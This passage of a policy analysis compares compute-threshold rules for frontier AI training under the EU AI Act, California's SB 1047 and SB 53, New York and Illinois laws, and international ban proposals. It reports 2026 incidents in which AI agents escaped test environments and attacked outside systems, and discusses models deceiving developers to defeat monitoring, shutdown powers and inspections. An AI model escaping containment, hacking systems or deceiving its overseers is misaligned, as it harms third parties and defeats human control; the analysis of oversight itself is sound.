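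The test also seems to leave a gap just above the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using another 2 × 10^24. The modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the second company has used less than a third of the original compute, so it does not become a provider under the test. The first company's model is still below the threshold, so neither company would clearly have to notify anyone. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

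### Rebutting the presumption, and designation below the threshold

When a provider notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. A provider that argues this before training has no test results, so it has to rely on forecasts, such as benchmark scores predicted from scaling laws, and on details of the model's design and data. This is the only case in which the Commission is likely to receive a full description of a model before training.

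The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of the notice and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A model near 10^25 FLOP therefore becomes easier to exempt as the leading models improve. Planned safeguards do not support an exemption, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing a risk that still exists. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply.

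Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, and the provider's duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

If the Commission learns of a model that a provider should have reported, it can also designate the model as one with systemic risk without a notice, and the provider's duties then date back to when the model met the condition. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it decides, using a separate list of criteria, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such a model. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

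Designation makes which models are regulated depend less on compute, but it gives little early warning, because evidence about a small model that nobody had to report will usually appear only after the model exists.

### From the decision to train to the EU market

The earlier example of a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips shows the order in which these duties apply. Suppose the developer settles the plan on January 5, 2027, 60 days before training starts, and releases the model in the EU a month after internal use begins.

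| Date | Event | Provider's duty |
|---|---|---|
| January 5 | The developer settles the plan and reserves the chips | Estimate cumulative compute |
| January 19 | Two weeks have passed | Last day to notify the Commission |
| March 6 | The large pre-training run starts | Assess and reduce systemic risks; protect the model and the cluster |
| March 9 | The run crosses 10^25 FLOP | The presumption applies to the model itself |
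| May 3 | Pre-training ends | Continue the risk assessment and keep counting compute |
| June 2 | Internal use begins | Continue the same safety duties |
| July 2 | The developer places the model on the EU market | Have the documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content and EU representative in place |

Before training, the developer has to give the Commission little more than a compute estimate. After sending the notice, it can begin training without waiting for a reply.

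The safety duties, which start in March, include evaluating the model, running adversarial tests to find weaknesses, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and its physical infrastructure. Their exact starting date is debatable. The law presumes high-impact capabilities only once the compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which happens on March 9, but the Commission considers that a model's life begins with the large pre-training run and that risk assessment should cover that whole life. The two readings differ by three days on this cluster and would differ by two weeks on one with 20,000 chips.

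The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, encourages informal contact with providers during training. The Commission expects providers to assess risks continuously, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions such as release. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it places the model on the market.

Providers can show that they meet the safety duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, while Meta refused to sign. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories give the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework (Measure 1.4) and a Model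 Report (Measure 7.7). The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists both documents alongside the notification.

The framework must also describe who in the company is responsible for overseeing, owning and monitoring risks and for providing independent assurance, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. The AI Office learns far more from these documents than from the compute notice. Providers that do not sign the Code must explain how they comply by other means, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

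The notification's value depends mostly on when the developer makes its estimate. In the example, a notice sent on January 19 arrives 134 days before internal use begins, enough for an authority that needs 90 days to prepare. If the developer instead made its first estimate on March 5, the day before training, and the Commission accepted that date, the notice would be due on March 19 and the lead time would fall to 75 days. A rule triggered only by crossing the threshold would set the deadline four days later, on March 23. The early trigger therefore adds very little warning when a developer has a large cluster, unless the Commission insists on an estimate when the developer commits the chips.

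### Enforcement and practice up to December 2026

The notification duty took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for the first year. During that year, it could accept rebuttals and designate models. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, request safety measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

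The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. Its listed enforcement powers do not include forbidding a training run, although its power to request measures against systemic risk may apply to a model in development.

Providers send their notifications through EU SEND, a confidential platform. As of December 2026, there was no public record of how many notifications the Commission had received, which models they covered or how long before training they had arrived. There was also no public sign that the Commission had accepted a rebuttal or designated a model. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but no confirmed list could be found. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether providers notify the Commission when they plan a training run, when they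 cross the threshold or when they are about to release the model.

The AI Office evidently has its own working list of providers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these providers received extra questions in the office's first formal requests, sent on August 24, 2026. He has direct knowledge of the process because his firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29 and describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Neither account mentions questions about planned training runs or late notifications.

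On October 11, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and had not named the companies. The requests did not mean that the Commission had found any company in breach of the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself.

The Commission has learned early about some dangers by other means. In late July 2026, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them privately about hacking incidents involving their models before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later reported that both companies had received requests for information. These contacts came after the attacks, but they gave officials details of what the models had done,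 which a compute estimate made before training could not have contained.

Staffing may limit what the Commission can do with any notification. The unit that supervises the most advanced models has 37 officials and had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on reporting by Politico. Its new head said in early 2026 that the unit was already talking to most providers of frontier models. These informal conversations may well give the unit earlier and fuller warning than the companies' notifications do.

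### The objection that the threshold is out of date

The threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, but training runs have grown since lawmakers chose it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, describes it as a 2023 threshold that tens of models were expected to pass within months. Many of these models will be well behind the frontier, but their developers will still have to notify and take on the safety duties. A unit of 37 people will have to find the few important notices among the many it receives.

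Defenders of the Act can reply that it allows for this. *Recital 111* describes 10^25 FLOP as an "initial" threshold that the European Commission should adjust as technology changes. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary through delegated acts, which change details of a law without a new legislative procedure. Until then, a provider whose model is clearly behind the frontier can rebut the presumption.

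Rebuttal is slow if dozens of models need it, because each provider has to prepare its own case and meet the duties while it waits, and the same small unit has to assess every case. Amending the threshold would cover all these models at once, but the Commission has been hesitant. It commissioned expert advice early, and its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published a report on training compute thresholds as one of six studies of general-purpose models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal note listed a review of the threshold as a priority for the year and gave the criteria for systemic risk lower priority. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The consolidated text of July 2026 still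 set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

It isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons to change it. As computation gets cheaper, more ordinary models cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. But better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same 10^25 FLOP, which is a reason to leave it unchanged or lower it. The threshold should rise if the aim is to track only the most advanced models, but if regulators want to know about any model that could do serious harm, raising it would remove some of the warnings just as smaller training runs become more dangerous.

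## California: from duties before training to a definition that starts with training

California has twice written a threshold of 10^26 operations into a bill on AI safety. Senate Bill (SB) 1047 would have required developers to put safeguards in place before starting to train a large model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold but requires less of developers, and mostly later in a model's development. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that the state's rules set a national standard in practice because most of the major AI companies operate there.

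### What SB 1047 required before training

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its last version, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training started. The developer estimated this cost.

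The cost condition would have shifted the threshold whenever prices changed. At the chip speed and utilisation used in the earlier tables, one chip performs about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs $139 million and the bill covers it. If the price falls to $1.20, the same run costs $83 million and the bill no longer applies. A developer could then use up to 1.2 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million. (Both prices are assumed for the sake of the arithmetic.)

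Companies that fine-tuned someone else's covered model had a separate threshold. A company that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, this is close to the threshold that the European Commission later adopted, which is one-third of the original model's training compute. Unlike the Commission's threshold, California's did not grow with the original model's compute, so it was stricter for companies that fine-tuned the largest models.

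The bill required a developer, "before beginning to initially train a covered model", to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-funded and expert attackers. The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control.

The developer also needed a written safety and security protocol describing how it would test whether the model, or a modified version of it, posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The protocol had to state the conditions for a shutdown and be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. A named senior employee had to ensure that the developer followed the protocol.

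None of these preparations depends on test results, so a developer can make them before training. The bill required the developer to assess the model itself later, before using it for anything other than training and evaluation. If the assessment found an unreasonable risk that the model could cause critical harm, the developer could not use it for those other purposes or release it. Because the bill also covered internal use, it was stricter than a rule triggered by release.

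SB 1047 came close to requiring notice before training. Before the run began, the developer would have had to publish the protocol, with sensitive passages removed, and send a copy to the state's Attorney General, who could ask for the full text. A company preparing its first covered model would therefore have revealed that it was about to train one. But the protocol did not have to give the run's size or starting date, and a company could presumably have reused the protocol for its next model. The Attorney General might then have received nothing new before the second run.

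SB 1047 would have required cloud companies and other operators of large computing clusters to keep records on customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator would have had to record the customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's computing. Operators would have kept the records for seven years and handed them over only if the Attorney General asked, whereas the federal proposal for foreign customers set a 15-day deadline for reports.

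Under the bill, the Attorney General could ask a court for an order against a company that violated it, and the court could presumably have stopped a run that began without the required safeguards. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The earlier example, a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, would cost about $278 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the maximum fine for a first violation would have been about $28 million.

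### The safety determination in the first version

The version that Wiener introduced also required developers to forecast a model's capabilities. Before starting to train, a developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. A developer could justify the determination on the basis that the new model would perform no better than an existing one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities.

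A developer that made the determination had to certify it to a new state office under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that could not make the determination had to put the safeguards in place before training and test the model afterwards.

Through the certificate, the state would have learned about some models before they existed, but only those that developers considered harmless. A developer planning the most capable model yet could not have used the comparison, because there was no stronger model to compare it with. It would have had to rule out dangerous abilities using scaling laws, which predict particular skills poorly.

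Legislators first renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and then removed it. In the final version, every developer of a covered model had to prepare the same safeguards before training and assess the finished model before using it. Companies no longer had to swear to a forecast they could not test, but the bill also lost its only provision requiring a developer to state, before training, how dangerous it expected a particular model to be.

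### The veto and the replies to it

In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for using size and cost to decide which models it covered. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its system in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards even to large systems' basic functions.

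A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 quotes another part of the message, in which Newsom accepted that the state needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences. He wanted them to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, and said any framework had to keep pace with the technology.

Small models can indeed be dangerous. The poison-designing version of MegaSyn described earlier would have fallen far below both thresholds. That is a reason to add other laws for specialised tools, as Heim and Koessler suggest, but not to leave large models unregulated. Extending SB 1047's duties to all small models would have placed far heavier burdens on start-ups and universities, and Newsom was also worried about holding back innovation.

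His argument about high-risk settings makes sense for rules on the use of AI, but it cannot guide a rule that acts before training, when nobody knows whether customers will use a general-purpose model to write advertisements or to run a power grid. A state that waits to see where companies deploy the model also cannot require security during training.

The objection about keeping pace is harder to answer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reports that critics argued the bill could become obsolete because nobody could update the threshold to include measures other than compute. It might then have caught routine work while missing smaller models with more efficient training. The bill would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to revise both compute thresholds every year from January 2027, with the approval of a new nine-member board. But the agency could have changed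 only the numbers, not replaced compute with another measure.

The agency also could not change the $100 million cost condition. If it had lowered the compute threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations because models of that size had become dangerous, the bill would still not have applied to them, because a run of that size costs about $69 million at $2 per chip-hour. A developer could have used about 7.2 × 10^25 operations before its costs reached $100 million. The critics were right that the bill could not fully adapt, but the dollar figure was more rigid than the compute threshold.

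After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They considered training compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes. The legislature then passed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 compute threshold, dropped the training-cost criterion and added one based on company revenue. Newsom signed it, which suggests that he could accept using compute to select models once the resulting duties were lighter.

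### Who becomes a frontier developer, and when

SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", which the enacted text (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The developer must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power.

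A company that intends a training run to cross 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer on the first day of training, which can be weeks or months before the run reaches that threshold. A company that has only chosen its design and reserved its chips is not yet a frontier developer. The definition therefore applies later than the proposed federal rule and the EU's notification duty, which both cover planned runs.

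The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Heavy post-training could therefore push the earlier run, planned at 9.6 × 10^25 operations, over the threshold. If the company plans this from the start, it becomes a frontier developer on the first day of pre-training, but if it decides on the extra training six months later, the law does not apply to it until then.

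The law appears to have a gap when two companies each do part of a model's training. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and another adds 2 × 10^25. The resulting model exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but read literally, the definition covers neither company, because neither used that many operations itself. The same wording exempts a small company that lightly fine-tunes an enormous published model, because the company itself used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

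Most of the demanding duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up could spend $278 million of investors' money on a training run and still fall outside this group if it had little revenue. If its revenue passed $500 million during 2027, it would become a large frontier developer in January 2028.

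Brookings reports a concern that companies might stay just under 10^26 operations or structure their businesses to avoid the revenue threshold. SB 53 makes the second tactic harder by counting affiliates' revenue. A company that stays under 10^26 gives up whatever the additional training would have added to its model. Complying with SB 53 costs little compared with a training run of that size, so few companies are likely to weaken a model just to avoid the law's duties.

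### What starts with training and what waits for release

Once a company is a large frontier developer, it must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", and review it at least once a year. The framework describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages risks from its own use of its models. The law sets no later starting date for the framework, so a large company beginning its first run above 10^26 should have one on the day the run starts.

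Several duties apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It may not punish employees who work on such risks for warning the Attorney General of a specific and substantial danger to the public.

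The protection for employees gives the state one way to learn about a dangerous model during training, but only if an employee sees the danger and is willing to report it. A routine notice would reach officials even when everyone at the company thought the run was safe.

A developer does not have to describe a particular model until it deploys the model, meaning it makes the model available to outsiders for purposes other than development or evaluation. Before or at deployment, it must publish a transparency report with the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

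Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer can set another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The summaries are confidential, and only officials who need the information can see them.

The table below applies both bills to the earlier run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips, using the same dates as for the AI Act. It assumes that SB 1047 had become law and that the company is a large frontier developer.

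| Date | Event | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 5 | Developer settles the plan | Nothing due yet | Nothing due for this run |
| March 6 | Pre-training starts | Security, shutdown capability and protocol must be in place | The definition of frontier developer is met; the framework must be in place |
| May 3 | Pre-training ends | Assessment must follow before any use | Nothing new due |
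| June 2 | Internal use begins | Assessment and safeguards must be complete | Risks go into the next summary on internal use |
| July 2 | Release | Signed compliance statement is due by this date | Transparency report is due |

If the company sends its summaries on June 1 and September 1, an assessment made on June 2, the day internal use begins, reaches the state 91 days later, which is 61 days after release. If the company assesses the risks in May, it can include the assessment in the June summary, which arrives one day before internal use. The law does not specify how long before internal use the company must assess the risks, so how much warning the state gets depends on the company's own procedures and calendar.

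SB 53 does not require a company to tell the state that it has become a frontier developer, that it plans a training run or that it has started one. A newcomer's first published framework might suggest that it has begun a large run, but established developers already have frameworks, so they need not publish anything new when they start another run. If the model is released on July 2, the developer can publish the transparency report that same day. The lead time is then zero for misuse by the public and minus 30 days for harm from internal use.

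The penalties are also smaller than SB 1047's. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, or about 0.4% of the $278 million in the example. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that fails to publish a transparency report breaks the law but does not face this fine.

A later analysis by the California Assembly fairly describes SB 53 as much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch", relying on transparency to hold developers accountable. The law lets the public compare what companies promise with what they later report, but it was not designed to give officials information about the next model.

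A proposed ballot measure would require companies to notify a state commission before expanding an AI system's capabilities, according to the official summary in Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026). That could give earlier warning than SB 53. But almost any training expands a model's capabilities in some way, so the commission would need a workable definition of an expansion to avoid a flood of notices.

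### The annual review of definitions

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider whether a person can tell, before starting to train or deploy a model, if the law will apply, "with an aim toward allowing earlier determinations if possible". It must also prefer definitions that are simple and that outsiders can verify.

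Despite the veto message, these criteria favour compute, because developers can estimate it in advance and cloud companies can check it. The department could recommend adding a capability test, but it would have to weigh this against the instruction to let companies know early whether the definition covers them.

The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can enact them. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute thresholds by regulation. If the department recommends a lower threshold in January 2027, the old one will still apply until a new law takes effect. In SB 53, the legislature found that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

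*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, still treats which companies the rules should cover as an open design choice. The report's main argument for the law is that it produces evidence about risks and how well companies manage them, which can guide later rules. Much of this evidence reaches the state only after the company has built the model, which makes it less useful for advance warning.

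### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, a threshold close to SB 1047's. It also covered models distilled from such a model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold.

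The June 2025 text treats distillation differently from the EU, which does not count the parent model's training towards the small model's total. Despite the low figure, New York's bill did not provide for early notice. It required a written safety protocol only before a developer deployed a frontier model, so a company could have trained the model first and published the protocol afterwards.

Illinois has since enacted SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in all three states as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus around publishing and following such frameworks. A state would not learn from any of these three tools that a particular training run is about to begin. A framework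 describes a company's general practice, and an incident report comes after something has gone wrong.

The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but a weaker reason to leave out advance notice, since a company can report its planned compute and dates whichever tests are in use.

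### Incidents that fell outside the law

Another limit of SB 53 became clear in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The law sets a high threshold for the incidents that companies must report, and advocates of tougher rules wanted a lower one that would include such hackings, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

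The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model, unauthorised access to its weights and theft of the weights each count if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that breaks into another company's servers, injures nobody and causes $10 million in damage would fall outside all of these provisions.

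The law has one category that requires no injury. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to defeat its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. But the category excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to provoke it. When an agent escapes from a cybersecurity test, the developer could argue that the exclusion applies or that the agent deceived no one. The state would then depend on the developer's reading of the law to learn of an escape that might be a useful warning about the developer's next model.

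In August 2026, after its models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On September 18, Newsom directed state agencies to recommend changes, including outside evaluators at AI companies, a mandatory "kill switch", and reports on a wider range of incidents in which developers lose control. CalMatters noted that some of these ideas had been in the bill he vetoed.

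### The November 2026 recommendations

The Government Operations Agency published its answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 16, after working with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Several of the report's proposals would extend oversight into the period before release, when SB 53 has few requirements about the model itself.

A California proposal would require large developers to meet minimum safety, security and transparency standards throughout the creation of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. The state would set these minimum standards and state-licensed organisations would turn them into tests, whereas under SB 53 each company writes its own framework and is accountable for following it.

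These evaluators would work continuously and give the state unredacted findings. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes independent testing through training, development and deployment. An evaluator with access during training could tell officials when a run had started, what an unfinished model could do and whether the company had changed its plans. Officials would learn far more from this than from a single compute estimate, provided the evaluator arrived early enough and had access to the training team.

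Auditors can find it difficult to stay independent of the companies they evaluate. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. The report recommends that the state consider assigning evaluators itself, and it recommends powers to revoke the licences of evaluators that lack independence or expertise.

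The report would shorten the deadline for reporting most critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. The escapes of 2026 would then be much harder to leave out. Faster reports cannot warn the state before a first incident, but they could alert it to a danger before the developer trains a larger version of the same model.

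Developers would also have to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that AI systems use for AI research. The state could limit that share. Depending on how much detail the law required, these reports might show that a company was devoting most of its chips to one large run. But they would be a poor substitute for notice before training, because the 58-day run in the example could begin just after one report and finish pre-training a month before the next.

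The state would gain the power to order a shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could challenge it in court. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports that companies' shutdown procedures would have to cover training runs as well as agents already in use. This requirement revives the central preparation in SB 1047, but officials could order a shutdown during training only if they knew about the run and had evidence that it was dangerous. That evidence would probably have to come from the evaluators or the company itself.

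None of this was law when the report appeared, and legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on December 7. Xavier Becerra, who won the election to succeed Newsom, has promised to work on the recommendations. Wiblin points out that when Becerra welcomed the report, he mentioned standards, independent verification, incident reports and shutdown powers, but not the limit on computing for AI research.

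The number of models the new rules cover may depend on when the law takes effect. According to Wiblin, a law that California passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. The legislature could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds majority in both houses. The governor could also call a special session, where a simple majority is enough but the law takes effect about three months after the session ends. If such a session ended on March 31, 2027, the law would take effect around the end of June. By then, the developer in the example would have finished pre-training and be two or three days from release.

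## Proposals that would hold a training run back

Under the proposed US reporting rule and the EU's AI Act, a developer that reports a training run does not have to wait for an answer before starting it. A stricter law could require the developer to meet certain conditions before starting or continuing the run, as SB 1047 would have done for security and shutdown, or ban the run altogether.

When a developer needs approval, the authority can take as long as it needs and no longer has to keep up with the training schedule. The developer bears the burden of the delay. But before training there is no model to test, so the authority has to judge the run from forecasts, earlier models and the planned safeguards.

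### The Frontier and Horizon thresholds

A 2023 proposal would set two compute thresholds. Inspectors would have to oversee any training run above the lower one, the "Frontier threshold". The rules would forbid runs above the higher one, the "Horizon threshold", by default.

The 2023 proposal counts more computation than the laws described so far. A developer would add up all the computation that contributed to a model, going back to before September 2021, including the training of any model it started from and any model that generated its training data. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to distil a small model from text written by a parent model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. The total would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP under the EU's method, half the reporting threshold, and 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP under the proposal.

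This would close the distillation gap, but it would also cover small changes to large models. A university that spent 10^21 FLOP adjusting a published model would have the original's 10^26 FLOP added to its total, and might need inspectors for a few hours of work. The developer would also have to trace the origin of its data. Text that provably existed before September 2021 would be exempt, but much of the newer text on the web comes from AI models, and a developer usually cannot tell which text does.

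Inspectors would work for a government or an international body and have no past or present conflict of interest with the developer. They would test the unfinished model for dangerous capabilities at several points, using a fixed share of the run's compute budget. If they saw evidence that the model was becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place, they could pause the run, and the developer could appeal. Testing during the run avoids much of the difficulty of judging a model in advance, because the run soon produces a partly trained model to test.

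The inspectors would need to test often when a run uses a large cluster. OpenAI's draft safety framework from the same year called for tests at least every time effective training compute, which also accounts for better methods, doubled. In the earlier run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, inspectors who applied that interval to raw compute and first tested at 10^25 FLOP on day 3 would test again on about days 6, 12, 23 and 46. If a dangerous ability appeared on day 25, they could miss it for three weeks.

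A run above the Horizon threshold would need much stronger support. A large majority of a neutral expert board would have to find the case for its safety mechanisms convincing, and the representatives of all participating countries would have to agree, so any one government could block it. The thresholds would rise slightly every day to prevent a jump in capabilities when a pause ended. The board could lower them if a discovery made training more efficient.

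The proposal leaves the registration of training plans and the tracking of chips for later work. Until those were in place, inspectors would have no reliable way to learn of a training run that a developer hid.

Later proposals differ widely on where a ban should begin. *Taking control* (2023) also combines a regulated tier with a prohibited one and recommends starting the ban at 10^24 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes plans that would allow training above 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP only in a joint international laboratory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Only four of them give numbers, and their bans start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

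Two of those four proposals would also limit the speed of a computing cluster. One would set the limit at 10^19 FLOP per second, the speed of about 10,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would need 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. A speed limit therefore gives an authority more time to act, even if the developer reports nothing until the day training starts.

### A draft agreement with a ban at 10^24 FLOP

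The lowest of those bans comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains their draft of a treaty that the United States and China would lead to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

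| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, written approval and monitoring |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

A developer with 100,000 chips would pass the 10^24 FLOP training limit in about seven hours. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it. People could keep using those models, but a separate limit on post-training would stop anyone from substantially improving them.

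Scher and colleagues would rather set limits by capability, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They chose a threshold of 10^24 FLOP because it is a little below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and close to the state of the art in August 2025. They did not expect models trained below that level with the methods of the time to be dangerous, and they wanted a margin in case methods improved. In their view, setting the threshold too high could be catastrophic, while setting it too low would mean losing some useful technology.

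That argument supports caution but not a particular number. The drafters call their figures best guesses, and the same reasoning could justify 10^23. Their ban would also cover models like those already in wide use, which they do not think could cause the catastrophe they fear.

Supporters of a ban want it to apply before training because a finished model is much harder to control. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) explains that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a few. Its weights are ordinary files that anyone with access can copy, so a country could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A government that waited for a dangerous test result before acting would have to monitor even small clusters from then on.

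For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a country would report the estimated compute before training starts and give a new technical body supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and either side could demand changes. The inspectors would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if its abilities or behaviour looked worrying.

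The approved list relies on a comparison to earlier models instead of a forecast of the new model's abilities. The first version of SB 1047 also allowed such a comparison. It cannot justify a training run that is larger or more novel than any before it, but the agreement bans those runs.

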